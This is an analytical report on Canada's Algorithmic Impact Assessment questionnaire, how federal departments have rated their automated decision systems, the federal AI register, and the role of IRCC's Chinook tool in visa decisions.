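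Suppose accurate answers would give a system 90 points, or 53.3%, but the team does not know the answers to three questions that should each add two points. If the lowest option for each is zero, following the instructions gives a raw score of 84, or 49.7%, which puts the system at Level II. The final-decision rule then does not apply, because the team did not know those three answers.

Such gaps are most likely early in a project, when nobody has seen the system work. A team may not yet know how long a wrong decision would affect someone, or how serious it would be to overlook an eligible person. The second AIA reduces the problem because the department should have test results by then. The 2024 draft also includes an "unsure" option, with a box for an explanation, for one question, which asks whether the training data represents the people served. This option could carry its own score,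 but the draft does not show point values.

The earlier TBS page required departments to answer each question. The May 2026 page only recommends this, so that the score is accurate, but it keeps the instruction to choose the lowest option. Choosing the highest option for unknown risks would give departments a reason to find out the answer. It would also place some harmless systems a level too high at the design stage, but departments could correct this before launch.

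### Serious decisions with moderate scores

Because the score is a sum, no single answer can put a system at Level III. A system given the highest-scoring answer to every question on impact and on the decision itself would have 52 + 8 = 60 points, or 35.5% of the maximum. That is well within Level II, and the system would need another 27 points from other areas to be clearly in Level III. The same two areas made up 38.9% of the maximum on the earlier questionnaire, so their combined weight has fallen slightly.

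The other four areas are together worth 109 points, or 64.5%, so a system could in theory reach Level III without scoring any points for impact or for the kind of decision.

Neither extreme is likely. Software for deciding disability benefits would use sensitive personal information and serve people with disabilities, and both would probably add points outside the impact area. The draft questionnaire's section on the project's risk profile also includes a question about whether the stakes are very high. But the weights matter for systems near the boundary. A system with simple technology and few data risks can stay at Level II even though its mistakes would do more harm than a Level III system's.

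This is hard to reconcile with the Directive's descriptions of the levels. In the 2023 text, Level III decisions are likely to have high impacts that can be difficult to reverse. A decision could fit that description even if the system behind it scored 45%. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat text, the score takes priority, because departments must apply the requirements "as determined by the Algorithmic Impact Assessment."

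In November 2024, TBS proposed changing the descriptions of the impact levels to cover risks from the data and from the system's context, including the technology and the people affected. The May 2026 page on the AIA also lists context and data among the factors that determine the level, whereas the earlier version distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration. The descriptions are now closer to what the questionnaire measures, but a decision with severe effects can still score below Level III.

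TBS could instead set a minimum, so that any decision with very high and irreversible effects on a person was at least Level III. A department would then have a strong reason to answer "high" rather than "very high" to the question that triggered the minimum. The present method has the advantage of adding up many answers, so each one matters less.

### Scores that fall between two bands

The published bands leave gaps between whole percentages. Level II ends at 50% and Level III starts at 51%, but a current score of 85 points is 50.3% and a score of 86 is 50.9%. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole percent, 85 is Level II and 86 is Level III. If it rounds down, both are Level II. If it assigns Level III to anything above 50%, both are Level III. Scores of 43, between Levels I and II, and of 127 and 128, between Levels III and IV, also fall in gaps.

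The tool is open source. According to the Government of Canada's documentation for the code, each answer has a label that ends in its weight, so an answer labelled "item1-3" adds three points. The documentation does not give a rounding rule. Rounding makes no difference for most systems, but for one with 85 or 86 points it could determine whether a person has to make the final decision.

The deduction creates two more uncertain cases, because raw scores of 100 and 101 fall to 85 and 85.85, both in the gap between Levels II and III.

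### Why TBS uses a score, and what critics say

TBS uses the score to measure risk. For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials responsible, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, on behalf of the World Privacy Forum, a research group. Hall described the scoring as a way to match how strict the requirements are to the level of risk. TBS sets the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. Using personal data adds points, for instance. This helps to explain why data can contribute slightly more to the total than impact, but it doesn't justify the difference.

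An early paper on the project, *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, gives broader reasons for assessing impact. An assessment can inform decisions, help institutions comply with the law, build public confidence and provide evidence of due diligence, which may limit an institution's liability. This last benefit gives departments a reason to complete the form, but less reason to look hard for risks that would raise the score.

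Kaye's main concern is that departments assess themselves and that the result is a number. A score can create its own risks if people make errors or misread it, especially when the tool is poorly documented. She also warns against reducing complex legal ideas about fairness to simple measurements. These criticisms also apply to similar tools in other countries, and Kaye does not identify a Canadian system that received the wrong level. The gaps between the bands and the treatment of unknown answers are more specific evidence that the score can be misleading.

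Deshaies said the quality of assessments varies, although he thought it had improved over five years. IT departments often handled the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to do them. TBS now recommends a team from several disciplines. Its officials answer questions and comment on drafts, but at the time of the interview departments did not have to work with them.

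Under the Government of Canada (2025) guide to peer review, experts provide an outside check by examining the AIA and its supporting documents for any system at Level II or above. A reviewer could therefore question a score of 84 that depended on three unknown answers. Level I systems need no review, so there is no outside check when a department underestimates the risk enough to place a system at Level I.

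Publishing the results also helps, because they include the raw, current and mitigation scores, so outsiders can tell whether a system received the deduction. The employment insurance workload tool did not, since its raw and current scores are both 30 in the Government of Canada results. An assessment can also inform the public even if its score is wrong. Kaye found that the assessments were the main public source of information on IRCC's automated systems. The immigration lawyer William Tao, who has criticized the AIA process, welcomed the unusually detailed documents that IRCC released with one assessment.

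Outsiders do not see the drafts, however. People can use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* as many times as they need, according to the start page of a version with around 80 questions. The tool displays the impact level and all three scores, and it stores the answers only on the user's computer. This helps a team learn what would make its system safer, but it also allows a team with a raw score of 95 and 61 mitigation points to look for one more point before it publishes anything.

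## How departments have classified their own systems

Departments publish their completed AIAs on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for data and documents. Kaye counted 22 there in August 2024. Departments have released at least six more since then, so the total is at least 28 if no department has withdrawn one.

The table lists 24 of them. The portal's catalogue gives a title and usually a release date for each one, but the impact level is in the results file attached to the entry.

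| Department | System | Released | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCC | Spouses and partners in Canada | August 2021 | II |
| IRCC | Overseas visitor visa triage | January 2022 | II |
| IRCC | Visitor record triage | October 2022 | II |
| IRCC | Privately sponsored refugees | December 2022 | II |
| IRCC | Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | December 2022 | II |
| IRCC | Emergency travel from Ukraine | January 2023 | II |
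| IRCC | In-Canada work permits | September 2023 | II |
| IRCC | International Experience Canada work permits | November 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| IRCC | Passport modernization | April 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| IRCC | Passport facial recognition | August 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| IRCC | Study permit extensions | November 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Canada Border Services Agency | ReportIn check-in app | November 2024 | Unconfirmed |
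| Canada Border Services Agency | Export Compliance Dashboard | October 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Canada Border Services Agency | Duties and taxes (CARM) | December 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | Employment insurance backlog triage | By August 2024 | II |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | Employment insurance workload tool | Undated | I |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | Inspections of employers of foreign workers | June 2025 | Unconfirmed |
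| Veterans Affairs Canada | Mental health benefit | December 2022 | Unconfirmed |
| Veterans Affairs Canada | Disability benefit decisions | January 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | ArriveCAN proof of vaccination | October 2021 | Unconfirmed |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Knockri staffing pilot | February 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Public Services and Procurement Canada | Pay backlog assistant | April 2024 | II |
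| Transport Canada | Air cargo targeting | By August 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Griffeye image classification | By August 2024 | Unconfirmed |

A search on 5 December 2026 confirmed one system at Level I, nine at Level II, and none at Level III or IV. No system is therefore confirmed to be subject to the final-decision rule, although some of the 14 systems with unconfirmed ratings could be. A few of those 14 have serious uses, such as checking the faces and locations of people who must report to the border agency, so a Level III rating among them would not be surprising.

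Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) accounts for 11 of the 24 ratings. Seven come from its *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to a member of Parliament that rates all seven systems Level II. Four of these systems use AI and three do not.

Detailed scores are available for four assessments.

| | In-Canada work permits | Employment insurance backlog triage | Employment insurance workload tool | Pay backlog assistant |
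|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire version | 0.10.0 | 0.9.1 | 0.10.0 | 0.10.0 |
| Raw impact score | 52 | 27 | 30 | 54 |
| Mitigation score | 35 | 27 | 29 | 37 |
| Current score | 52 | 27 | 30 | 46 |
| Level | II | II | I | II |

The percentages below for version 0.10.0 use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. On that scale, a system needed 65 points to be clearly at Level III.

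### Work permits

IRCC's assessment for work permits covers two tools for people who apply from inside Canada, one for recent graduates and one for other extensions. Both sort applications by complexity and can find a routine applicant eligible, but they cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks whether anything, such as a criminal record, bars the applicant from Canada, and makes the final decision on every application.

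In the Government of Canada results, six answers worth four points each account for 24 of the 52 points. In three of them, IRCC said that the stakes of the decisions are very high, that the tools make assessments requiring judgment or discretion, and that one part of the department built them for another part to use. In the other three, it said that the tools use personal information, draw data from several sources and connect to other IT systems.

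IRCC also answered that the decision would have "little to no impact" on applicants' rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and each answer scored one point. These answers are hard to reconcile with the very high stakes of a work permit, which determines whether someone may lawfully hold a job in Canada. IRCC explains that the tools only sort and approve applications, and that officers handle every possible refusal as they did before. But this explanation covers only the impact of the tools, when the question was about the impact of the decision.

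IRCC's reading has some merit. If the tool never finds an applicant ineligible, and the officer who gets her file is as careful as before, the automation has not harmed her. But the same reasoning would give a low impact score to almost any system that leaves refusals to officers, whatever is at stake for the applicant.

The 35 mitigation points were two short of the 37 needed for the 15% deduction. Two more points would have lowered the current score to 44.2 and left the system at Level II.

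### Two ratings for employment insurance recalculations

Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC) has published two assessments of a model that predicts whether an officer's recalculation of an old employment insurance claim would increase the benefit, decrease it or leave it unchanged. ESDC can then close the files with no predicted change and give officers the rest. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

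The raw score rose from 27 in the first assessment to 30 in the second, but the level fell from II to I, mainly because TBS had changed the questionnaire in between. Level II requires more than 25% of the maximum score, so the maximum in the first assessment must have been below 108. In the later version it was 126, which put 30 points at about 24%.

ESDC's answers also changed. In the first set of Government of Canada results, it said the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. In the results for the workload tool, it said the project was not. If it had repeated its earlier answer, the second assessment would have scored 33 points, or 26.2%, putting the tool at Level II. ESDC would then have had to arrange a peer review and notify claimants of the system.

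ESDC also changed its account of the human role. The first time, it answered that the system would replace a decision a human would otherwise make. The second time, it chose "partial automation", although it still planned to close files based on the model's prediction. Staff spot-check a random sample of the no-change files, and an officer does the recalculation if a claimant asks about their file. Recalculation on request helps only claimants who know to ask, and at Level I ESDC does not have to notify them.

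ESDC reported that the model identifies no-change claims with 90% accuracy. The first assessment also gives the probability of a change as around 10%. If that is the share of all claims in which a recalculation would change the benefit, labelling every claim "no change" would be right about as often as the model. ESDC estimated that people entitled to more lose a median of $300 and an average of $900 when the model wrongly closes their files. The second assessment omits these dollar figures.

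This is the closest any scored system comes to changing level on reassessment, but it is unclear whether the second assessment was a reassessment. ESDC did not label it an update of the first, which described a one-time exercise, while the second described a continuing workload tool. However, the same employee completed both, and the model's task is the same. The final-decision rule applies at neither level, so the change did not affect whether it applied.

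### A deduction that changed nothing

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype assistant for pay agents working through the backlog of federal pay cases, many of them caused by the Phoenix pay system. The assistant compares an employee's account with pay policies and procedures, writes a summary and recommends steps to resolve the case. The pay agent can see how the assistant arrived at each recommendation, correct errors and decide what to do.

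This is the only one of the four assessments that earned the mitigation deduction, scoring 37 mitigation points, the minimum needed to qualify. The deduction lowered its score from 54 to 46. But 54 was 42.9% of the maximum, which is already Level II, so the level did not change. None of the four systems started at Level III, and there is no confirmed case of the deduction lowering a system to a level where the final-decision rule no longer applies.

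Departments also interpret the same question differently. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) answered that its clients, pay agents and federal employees with pay problems, are particularly vulnerable, which added three points. IRCC said that work permit applicants are not particularly vulnerable, and ESDC said the same of employment insurance claimants.

PSPC rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, which added a point to its score, because the tool would spare its pay agents repetitive work and improve their job satisfaction. IRCC gave the lowest rating because its tools would not harm applicants. A higher impact score therefore does not necessarily mean that a department expects more harm.

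PSPC gave the prototype the lowest rating for its effect on people's economic interests, partly because it used synthetic data. A payroll error can cost an employee a good deal of money, so a version that handled real cases might deserve a higher rating. The published assessment is the design-phase version, not the one due before launch.

### Border services, veterans and the police

The Canada Border Services Agency's three systems differ in how much work they leave to people. ReportIn, a voluntary phone app for people who must report regularly to the agency, uses facial recognition to confirm their identity and location data to confirm where they are. The Government of Canada record for the assessment includes a commitment that trained staff will review every report. Global News, which described the assessment before the government posted it, reported that the agency built the app to replace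 a voice recognition system it was phasing out because of "failing technology".

At the other two, human involvement varies more. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Using automation to assess the risk of export shipments* explains that the Export Compliance Dashboard rates the risk of each shipment, and officers use the rating, other tools and their expertise to decide whether to examine it. An officer may never look closely at a shipment with a low rating, but in that case nobody has refused the exporter anything.

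CARM, the Canada Border Services Agency's system for duties and taxes on commercial imports, calculates what an importer owes, including penalties and interest, and determines whether a transaction needs an officer's approval. The agency's *How automation is used to account for imported commercial goods in Canada* calls the system "only partially automated" because officers review transactions and remain responsible for final decisions. The Government of Canada record states that human intervention and overriding are possible "in all scenarios". This commitment is weaker than the one for ReportIn because an officer can have the power to override a penalty without ever seeing it, and that power alone would not satisfy the final-decision rule at Level III.

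Veterans Affairs Canada has published assessments for its mental health benefit and for software that supports disability benefit decisions, but the levels of both remain unconfirmed. Those levels would test the scale better than an export dashboard's level, because these decisions can affect a sick or injured person's income and treatment.

The police example is Griffeye, which the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) uses to help categorize images and videos of child sexual exploitation. Sorting an image does not by itself affect a suspect's legal position, but it could contribute to opening an investigation into someone's conduct, which the scope guide counts as an administrative decision. Griffeye's impact level is also unconfirmed.

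### The AI Register

In November 2025 the government launched a register of AI systems in the federal public service. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries, which came from 42 organizations. Most of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies had no entries.

The researchers counted the systems by user, developer and stage of development. They then coded the text of each entry using a framework that separates the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion left to staff. The first author did the initial coding and refined it in discussion with the other three. They did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretation.

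| Feature | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Deployed for internal use | 86% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Data practices unspecified | 24.4% |
| Developed in-house | 43.3% |
| Developed by outside vendors | 38.1% |

There is no published figure for how many of the 409 systems have an AIA. The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include the system's users, data sources and vendor, but not its impact level. At least three systems in the register have an AIA: ReportIn, the Export Compliance Dashboard and the employment insurance workload tool. Even if all 28 known AIAs matched an entry, they would cover about 7% of the register.

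That percentage is a poor measure of compliance, because the two lists have different purposes. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* presents them under separate headings. The register covers AI for any use, including legal research services, weather prediction and chatbots that answer employees' questions. Most of these have no part in an administrative decision. The register also includes systems still in development, and a fraud detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the Directive does not cover.

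An AIA can also cover software that contains no AI. IRCC's work permit tools, for example, apply rules that staff wrote, and one AIA covers two of these tools. So a complete register and a complete set of AIAs would still have different totals.

A closer comparison would start with the roughly 88 of the 409 systems that use personal information, since a system that helps decide someone's application will almost always need some. Not all of the 88 support decisions, though, and about 100 other entries do not specify their data practices. The border agency's SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

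Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI systems as reliable tools and leaves out the human work needed to run them. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or notice when it is wrong, and many entries for tools that classify or summarize do not mention uncertainty. The researchers call these omissions "bureaucratic silences". Their evidence is the text of the entries, which shows what departments chose to write but not how officers work, so a department could train its staff well without mentioning it there.

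The Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) are the more useful of the two for understanding the final-decision rule. In its AIA for the workload tool, Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC) answered that the system cannot produce reasons for its decisions, that its audit trail does not show who the authorized decision-maker is, and that users have no way to give feedback.

### Why the ratings are low

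Departments may simply be automating low-risk steps and leaving the difficult ones to people. The work permit tools fit this explanation, since they handle routine approvals while officers handle everything that could end in a refusal. ESDC's model worked on claims that were no longer active. The Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides refugee claims, reported in the 2023 written answer that it had conducted no AIAs and bought no AI or automated decision-making services since March 2019. If that is typical, departments have been slowest to automate the decisions most likely to reach Level III.

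The register's figure of 86% for internal use gives this explanation less support than it might seem to, because an internal tool can still determine what happens to someone outside the government. ESDC's staff use the workload tool, for example, but a claimant loses money when the model is wrong.

The Directive may have encouraged cautious design. A department that wants to avoid the stricter requirements at Level III has a reason to build a tool that can approve but not refuse. If departments have done this, the low ratings would suggest that the policy works, because it kept people in charge of refusals before any system needed a Level III rating. This is hard to confirm because departments do not publish the designs they rejected. IRCC could also have chosen an approvals-only design to avoid litigation over automated refusals.

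The less charitable explanation is that departments mark themselves leniently, since a lower level means less work and the people who answer the questions often want the project to go ahead. The two employment insurance assessments are the best evidence. One changed answer about public scrutiny was enough to keep the second at Level I, and that answer was a matter of opinion. ESDC did not publish a reason for the change, though there may have been a good one, since the old backlog and the continuing workload are somewhat different projects. Another changed answer, that the tool connects to other IT systems, added four points to the score, so not all the changes favoured the department.

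The work permit assessment allows a rough test of how much lenient scoring could affect whether the final-decision rule applies. Suppose a sceptical outsider rated the effects on applicants' rights, dignity, health and economic interests as high, and judged the applicants particularly vulnerable. PSPC's answers show that a moderate effect scores two points and that vulnerable clients add three. If a high effect scores three, the outsider would add eight points for the effects and three for vulnerability. The total would be 63, exactly 50% of the maximum, so the system would still be at Level II.

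She could get it to Level III by also changing something else, such as deciding that a refusal is harder to reverse than IRCC thinks. IRCC could then find the two mitigation points it lacked, and the deduction would bring the system comfortably back to Level II. Lenient answers may well have lowered the score, but they do not fully explain the level, because the questionnaire itself makes Level III hard to reach for a system that assists an officer, even when the decision matters greatly to the applicant.

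Based on four scored assessments, departments' choice of low-risk steps to automate and the design of the questionnaire probably explain more of the Level II ratings than lenient marking does. This conclusion could change if the veterans' benefits or ReportIn assessments turned out to have scores just below the Level III boundary. Outsiders also cannot check many of the answers. IRCC withholds the rules its work permit tools apply, to protect the integrity of the immigration system, so outsiders cannot test its statement that each rule is clearly linked to the legal requirements. ESDC answered that it logs overrides, but the form does not require it to publish the number.

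Officers make the final decision on every work permit application, although the rule does not require this for a system rated Level II. The Directive's row on human involvement would not prevent IRCC from letting the tools issue routine permits without an officer, provided the system stayed at Level II. The department would have to update its assessment, and its answer on the type of automation would presumably add points. On the questionnaire it used in 2023, the system would need 13 more points to be clearly at Level III.

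## Chinook and the visa officer's decision

In a written answer to Parliament in late 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) said it had published more AIAs than any other federal department. The seven it listed did not include one for Chinook, the software its officers have used since 2018 to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook, which began as an Excel tool, shows an officer the main facts of several applications on one screen and suggests wording for refusals. IRCC says that officers make every decision, but critics say that the display and the suggested wording affect what officers decide.

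### Why IRCC built Chinook

IRCC keeps its files in the Global Case Management System (GCMS), where an officer has to go through several screens to review one application. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, the screens can load slowly enough to delay processing, especially in offices with limited bandwidth.

The number of applications was also growing quickly. Between 2011 and 2019, overseas applications rose by 109% for temporary resident visas, 147% for work permits and 222% for study permits, according to court documents cited in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021).

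Much of what the public knows about Chinook comes from Andie Daponte, an IRCC director who gave sworn evidence in *Ocran*, a challenge to a refused study permit. Daponte was on the team that built the tool. Immigration officers and in-house technical staff wrote the first version in Visual Basic for Applications, Excel's built-in programming language. Under cross-examination, Daponte said no legal experts oversaw the early work.

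IRCC deployed the first version of Chinook in March 2018. IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, treats 2018 as a pilot year and dates the official launch to 2019. Officers do not have to use the tool.

For about three years, applicants had no easy way to learn of Chinook. IRCC did not mention it on its website until 2021, the year Daponte's affidavits reached the Federal Court. The journalism group IJF's *A-2021-70080* (2022) lists two of these affidavits, one from around April in a case called *Zahra* and the *Ocran* affidavit from around July.

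### A visitor visa application in Chinook

Suppose the woman in Manila wants to attend a wedding in Canada, and the visa office uses Chinook. The tool extracts details such as her age, gender, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from GCMS and puts them in a spreadsheet with details from other people's applications. An officer is assigned a set of these files to work through. In May 2022, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada told the committee that Chinook sorts files by their status in GCMS, not by keywords or phrases.

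A program assistant may add a summary of the applicant's finances and travel history to the spreadsheet before the officer decides. The officer then has a colleague's reading of the bank statements as well as the data from the form, much as the senior officer in *Baker* had a junior officer's notes.

Chinook also shows keywords and risk indicators on the applications they match. Officers submit these terms for entry into the tool. Keywords can help applicants by identifying events that may justify faster processing. IRCC gives weddings and conferences as examples, so the Manila file might be processed sooner. A risk indicator alerts the officer to a trend that IRCC has detected or to some other concern. IRCC withholds keywords related to investigations and risk profiles, saying that releasing them could encourage fraud.

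Some risk indicators can come from outside Chinook. According to evidence summarized by the judge in the Federal Court case *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, one of IRCC's Level II systems, searches for patterns associated with fraud and other adverse findings. A separate process screens its results for bias before any of them can become risk indicators in Chinook. IRCC also says that Chinook displays notes from other automated tools, such as a note that an applicant is a minor or has another application open. IRCC has told Parliament that its advanced analytics "operate independently of Chinook", which is accurate about how the systems run, but officers may still see their output in Chinook.

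When the officer opens Chinook, a message warns her that the display "does not replace reviewing documents" and tells her to write an individual note if the standard refusal notes do not reflect her reasons. Meurrens quotes the message in *Chinook* from an IRCC affidavit.

She then reads the columns in Module 3 of the tool, and can open the applicant's documents as she reads. She can also type working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note". A note might remind her to check the letter from the applicant's employer.

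The officer makes the decision in Module 4. If she refuses the visa, a window called the notes generator lists grounds she can select. If she selects family ties and finances, for example, Chinook suggests wording for both, and she can edit it or write her own.

Finally, the decision, any refusal reasons and any flags go into GCMS, which remains the official record. If the application had no flags, the relevant field reads "N/A". The notes in *Mehrara* also recorded that the officer had used "Chinook 3+". IRCC instructs officers to delete the spreadsheet the same day.

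On this account, the application stays undecided until an officer acts, so a person makes the final decision, at least formally. It is harder to establish how much the officer reads before deciding.

### Whether officers open the full file

Daponte testified that the officer who makes the final decision has to review "everything" and make sure she agrees with an assistant's notes. But Chinook does not track whether the officer opens the documents in GCMS, and it has no function that lets managers review how an officer reached a decision. Whether officers fulfil their duty to read the file therefore depends on their training and diligence.

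In its February and May 2022 briefings, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada said that officers continue to review "all client-submitted information", but it left out "all" in the February 2024 version. This may be only an edit, since the 2024 briefing repeats that Chinook does not lead to a less thorough review.

Lawyers suspect otherwise because of the letters their clients receive. William Tao told Balakrishnan that people had begun to bring him refusals in standard language that sounded as if nobody had looked at the documents. Abigail Ocran's refusal gave two reasons that seemed to conflict. The officer thought the person paying for her studies, her uncle in Canada, was too distant a connection, but also that her family ties to Canada might keep her from leaving.

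A poor refusal letter is weak evidence that the officer skipped the file, because an officer can read every page and still choose badly from a list. Officers also wrote poor letters before 2018. The court dismissed Ocran's case in February 2022, so her refusal stood. Still, one would expect letters like these if an officer had relied only on the spreadsheet.

The number of applications an officer handles together is also uncertain. Neither side disputes that she can view several on one screen and complete administrative steps for them in batches. Lawyers often call this bulk processing, which suggests that she also decides them together. IRCC says that she reviews each one and that batching only saves clicks. Daponte could not confirm how many officers used the tool or which version they had. Zyfi (2023), in *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes*, counts 32 offices abroad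 and one in Ottawa.

### What happens to the working notes

IRCC gives two reasons for deleting the spreadsheets. Each one contains many people's personal information, and staff would have to redact it heavily before releasing it. Deleting the spreadsheets does reduce the risk of a privacy breach.

A department spokesperson told Balakrishnan that all the information in Chinook is available in the system of record. In *Ocran*, the government similarly argued that the court record was complete because it contained the spreadsheet's information "in another format" (memorandum quoted in Hahn, *The role of AI in the immigration space*). The sworn evidence supports this except for officers' working notes. Officers copy the reasons, indicators and flagged words into GCMS, but not those notes.

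How much the loss of these notes matters depends on what officers write in them. If the note is "check employer letter", the applicant loses nothing when it disappears. But suppose an officer writes "employer letter looks fake" and then refuses the visa with standard wording about weak employment ties. An officer who doubts an applicant's honesty should normally give her a chance to respond, and the note would be the best evidence of that doubt. Without it, the applicant would see only the reason about employment and would have little basis for arguing that she should have had that chance.

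IRCC answers that working notes are temporary reminders, which the officer's final notes replace. In *Mehrara*, the judge accepted this but added that deleting everything daily might not be best practice. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, the applicants' lawyer in that case, had argued in 2021 that a court may be unable to review a decision if nobody can trace how the officer got from the documents to the result.

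In July 2025, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada began sending the final notes with refusal letters for some temporary residence applications. Before that, applicants generally had to request them. The change does not restore the working notes.

### Processing times

IRCC says Chinook has increased the number of applications an office can process by up to 35%, depending on the office. A sample study of overseas offices in December 2020 found a smaller efficiency gain of 18% to 30%.

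If an officer needed 20 minutes per file with GCMS alone, processing 35% more files in the same hours would leave just under 15 minutes for each. An 18% gain would leave about 17. IRCC attributes the improvement to fewer delays from slow systems and connections, but it also credits the tool with a "shorter review time per application". It has not published how much of the time saved comes from less waiting and how much from less reading. The difference matters because an applicant might be harmed if the officer spends less time on her documents, but not if the officer only spends less time waiting for screens to load.

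IRCC could compare offices to find out whether Chinook saved time almost entirely by reducing loading times. If so, offices with fast connections should have gained very little from it.

Zyfi's conference slides give an average of 11 minutes per file, without a source or an explanation of which tasks the figure includes. At that rate, an officer would finish about 40 files in a 7.5-hour day. The law firm BCF (2024) writes that officers often have only a few minutes to review and decide an application, but it attributes this to the volume of applications and presents Chinook as IRCC's response. In *Mehrara*, the applicants estimated how long the officer could have spent on their files. The government disputed the estimate, and the judge found that it depended on untested assumptions.

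These figures do not show how long officers spend on the documents, but they suggest that Chinook alone could not have absorbed the growth in applications. A 35% gain is much smaller than a 222% increase in study permit applications, so IRCC would also have had to add staff, automate further or accept longer queues.

### Study permit refusals

The refusal rate for study permits rose after IRCC introduced Chinook. The figures below for years up to 2020 come from court documents that Balakrishnan reported. The PIE News (2022) gives a lower figure for 2020 and an estimate for 2021.

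| Year | Refusal rate | Use of Chinook |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 31% | None |
| 2017 | 33% | None |
| 2018 | 34% | Pilot from March |
| 2019 | 40% | Official launch |
| 2020 | 53% (49% in The PIE News) | In use |
| 2021 | About 40% | In use |

In cross-examination, Edos Omorotionmwan, Ocran's lawyer, asked Daponte whether Chinook had caused the increase. On the advice of government counsel, Daponte did not answer. Omorotionmwan remarked that "we all know why." In a written question in the House of Commons, an MP also asked the government to explain the increase (openparliament.ca, 2022).

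The timing gives critics some support. The rate rose by one percentage point in the pilot year and by six in the year of the official launch, when more officers were presumably using the tool. But the rate was already rising before 2018, and the largest jump came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted both applications and processing. It soon fell back to roughly its 2019 level while officers were still using Chinook, which would be hard to explain if the tool alone had pushed it up to 49% or 53%.

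The mix of applicants may also have changed. With so many more people applying, a larger share of applications could have been weak or come from countries where officers already refused most students. Either change would have raised the national refusal rate even if every officer had kept to the same standard.

IRCC replied in 2022 that refusal and approval rates vary from year to year and that officers decide each case on its facts. This is true but does not explain the increase. A better test would compare refusal rates for similar applications, in the same office and the same months, with and without Chinook. IRCC may have the data to do this, because the tool is optional and at least some GCMS notes record its use. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that officers choose Chinook for their simpler files.

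The available figures therefore do not show that Chinook caused more refusals, though they do not rule out a smaller effect, such as a few extra refusals per hundred applications in the offices that relied on it most.

### How the display and standard wording could affect a decision

Tao objects mainly that the display separates facts such as age and nationality from the applicant's own account. The woman in Manila might explain in her documents that she is 24, has a permanent job and wants to see her sister get married, but the officer first sees her in the spreadsheet as an unmarried 24-year-old from the Philippines. Tao thinks this puts possible triggers for discrimination "front and centre".

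Tao also worries about the flags, because officers can decide what counts as a risk and visa offices are already inconsistent with one another. An office that had caught several false bank letters from one city might flag every applicant who mentioned that city. The flag would be a reasonable prompt to check the letter, but an officer with little time might treat it as a reason to refuse.

How often this happens is unknown, because IRCC does not keep global statistics on indicators and keywords. The officer in *Mehrara* testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were. The file she refused had none, so they did not influence that decision. An officer who does not recognize the indicators is unlikely to be relying on them, but her answer is hard to reconcile with IRCC's earlier statement to Parliament that they exist to notify officers of trends.

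The notes generator raises a separate concern. An officer who refuses a visa has to give a rationale, which takes time, whereas IRCC's description of the tool mentions no such step for approvals. Standard wording reduces this extra work, which could sway an undecided officer towards refusal at the end of a long day. Zyfi goes further and calls Chinook a "refusal mechanism" for applicants from Global South countries with high application volumes. Zyfi also describes the decision-making process as reversed, which presumably means that the officer chooses the outcome and then finds reasons for it.

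The sequence of steps fits that description, since the generator appears only after the officer has decided to refuse. But people often reach a conclusion before they write it up, and the software does not choose the grounds for refusal. The more specific danger is that an officer with an unusual concern will pick the closest item on the list, and the applicant will receive a reason that was not the real one. IRCC anticipates this in its opening message, which tells officers to write their own note if the standard ones do not fit. It is not known how often officers write their own.

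*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes one refusal, in *Safarian*, where the notes were largely standard text that appeared to come from Chinook and the judge found the reasons illogical. A single case is little evidence of how common such refusals are.

IRCC replies that Chinook rearranges information the officer already has. An IRCC official told a committee in June 2022 that the tool "does not add any bias to a person's decision-making" (openparliament.ca, 2022). Sean Fraser, then the immigration minister, was a little more cautious. *Immigration minister defends use of Chinook processing tool* (Hemmadi, 2022) reports that Fraser had seen data suggesting that applicants get a fair opportunity to make their case, and that he promised to keep watching such tools closely.

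The official's answer holds only if bias has to come from the software. An officer who already distrusts young single applicants may act on that distrust more readily when age and marital status are the first things she sees, even though Chinook has added no information. But an officer who sees the same fields in the same order for every applicant may also be less likely to overlook a fact in an applicant's favour. Moayyed acknowledged that a better interface could bring speed, lower costs and clearer standards, but said that many of her clients would rather pay a higher fee for a thorough review by a trained officer.

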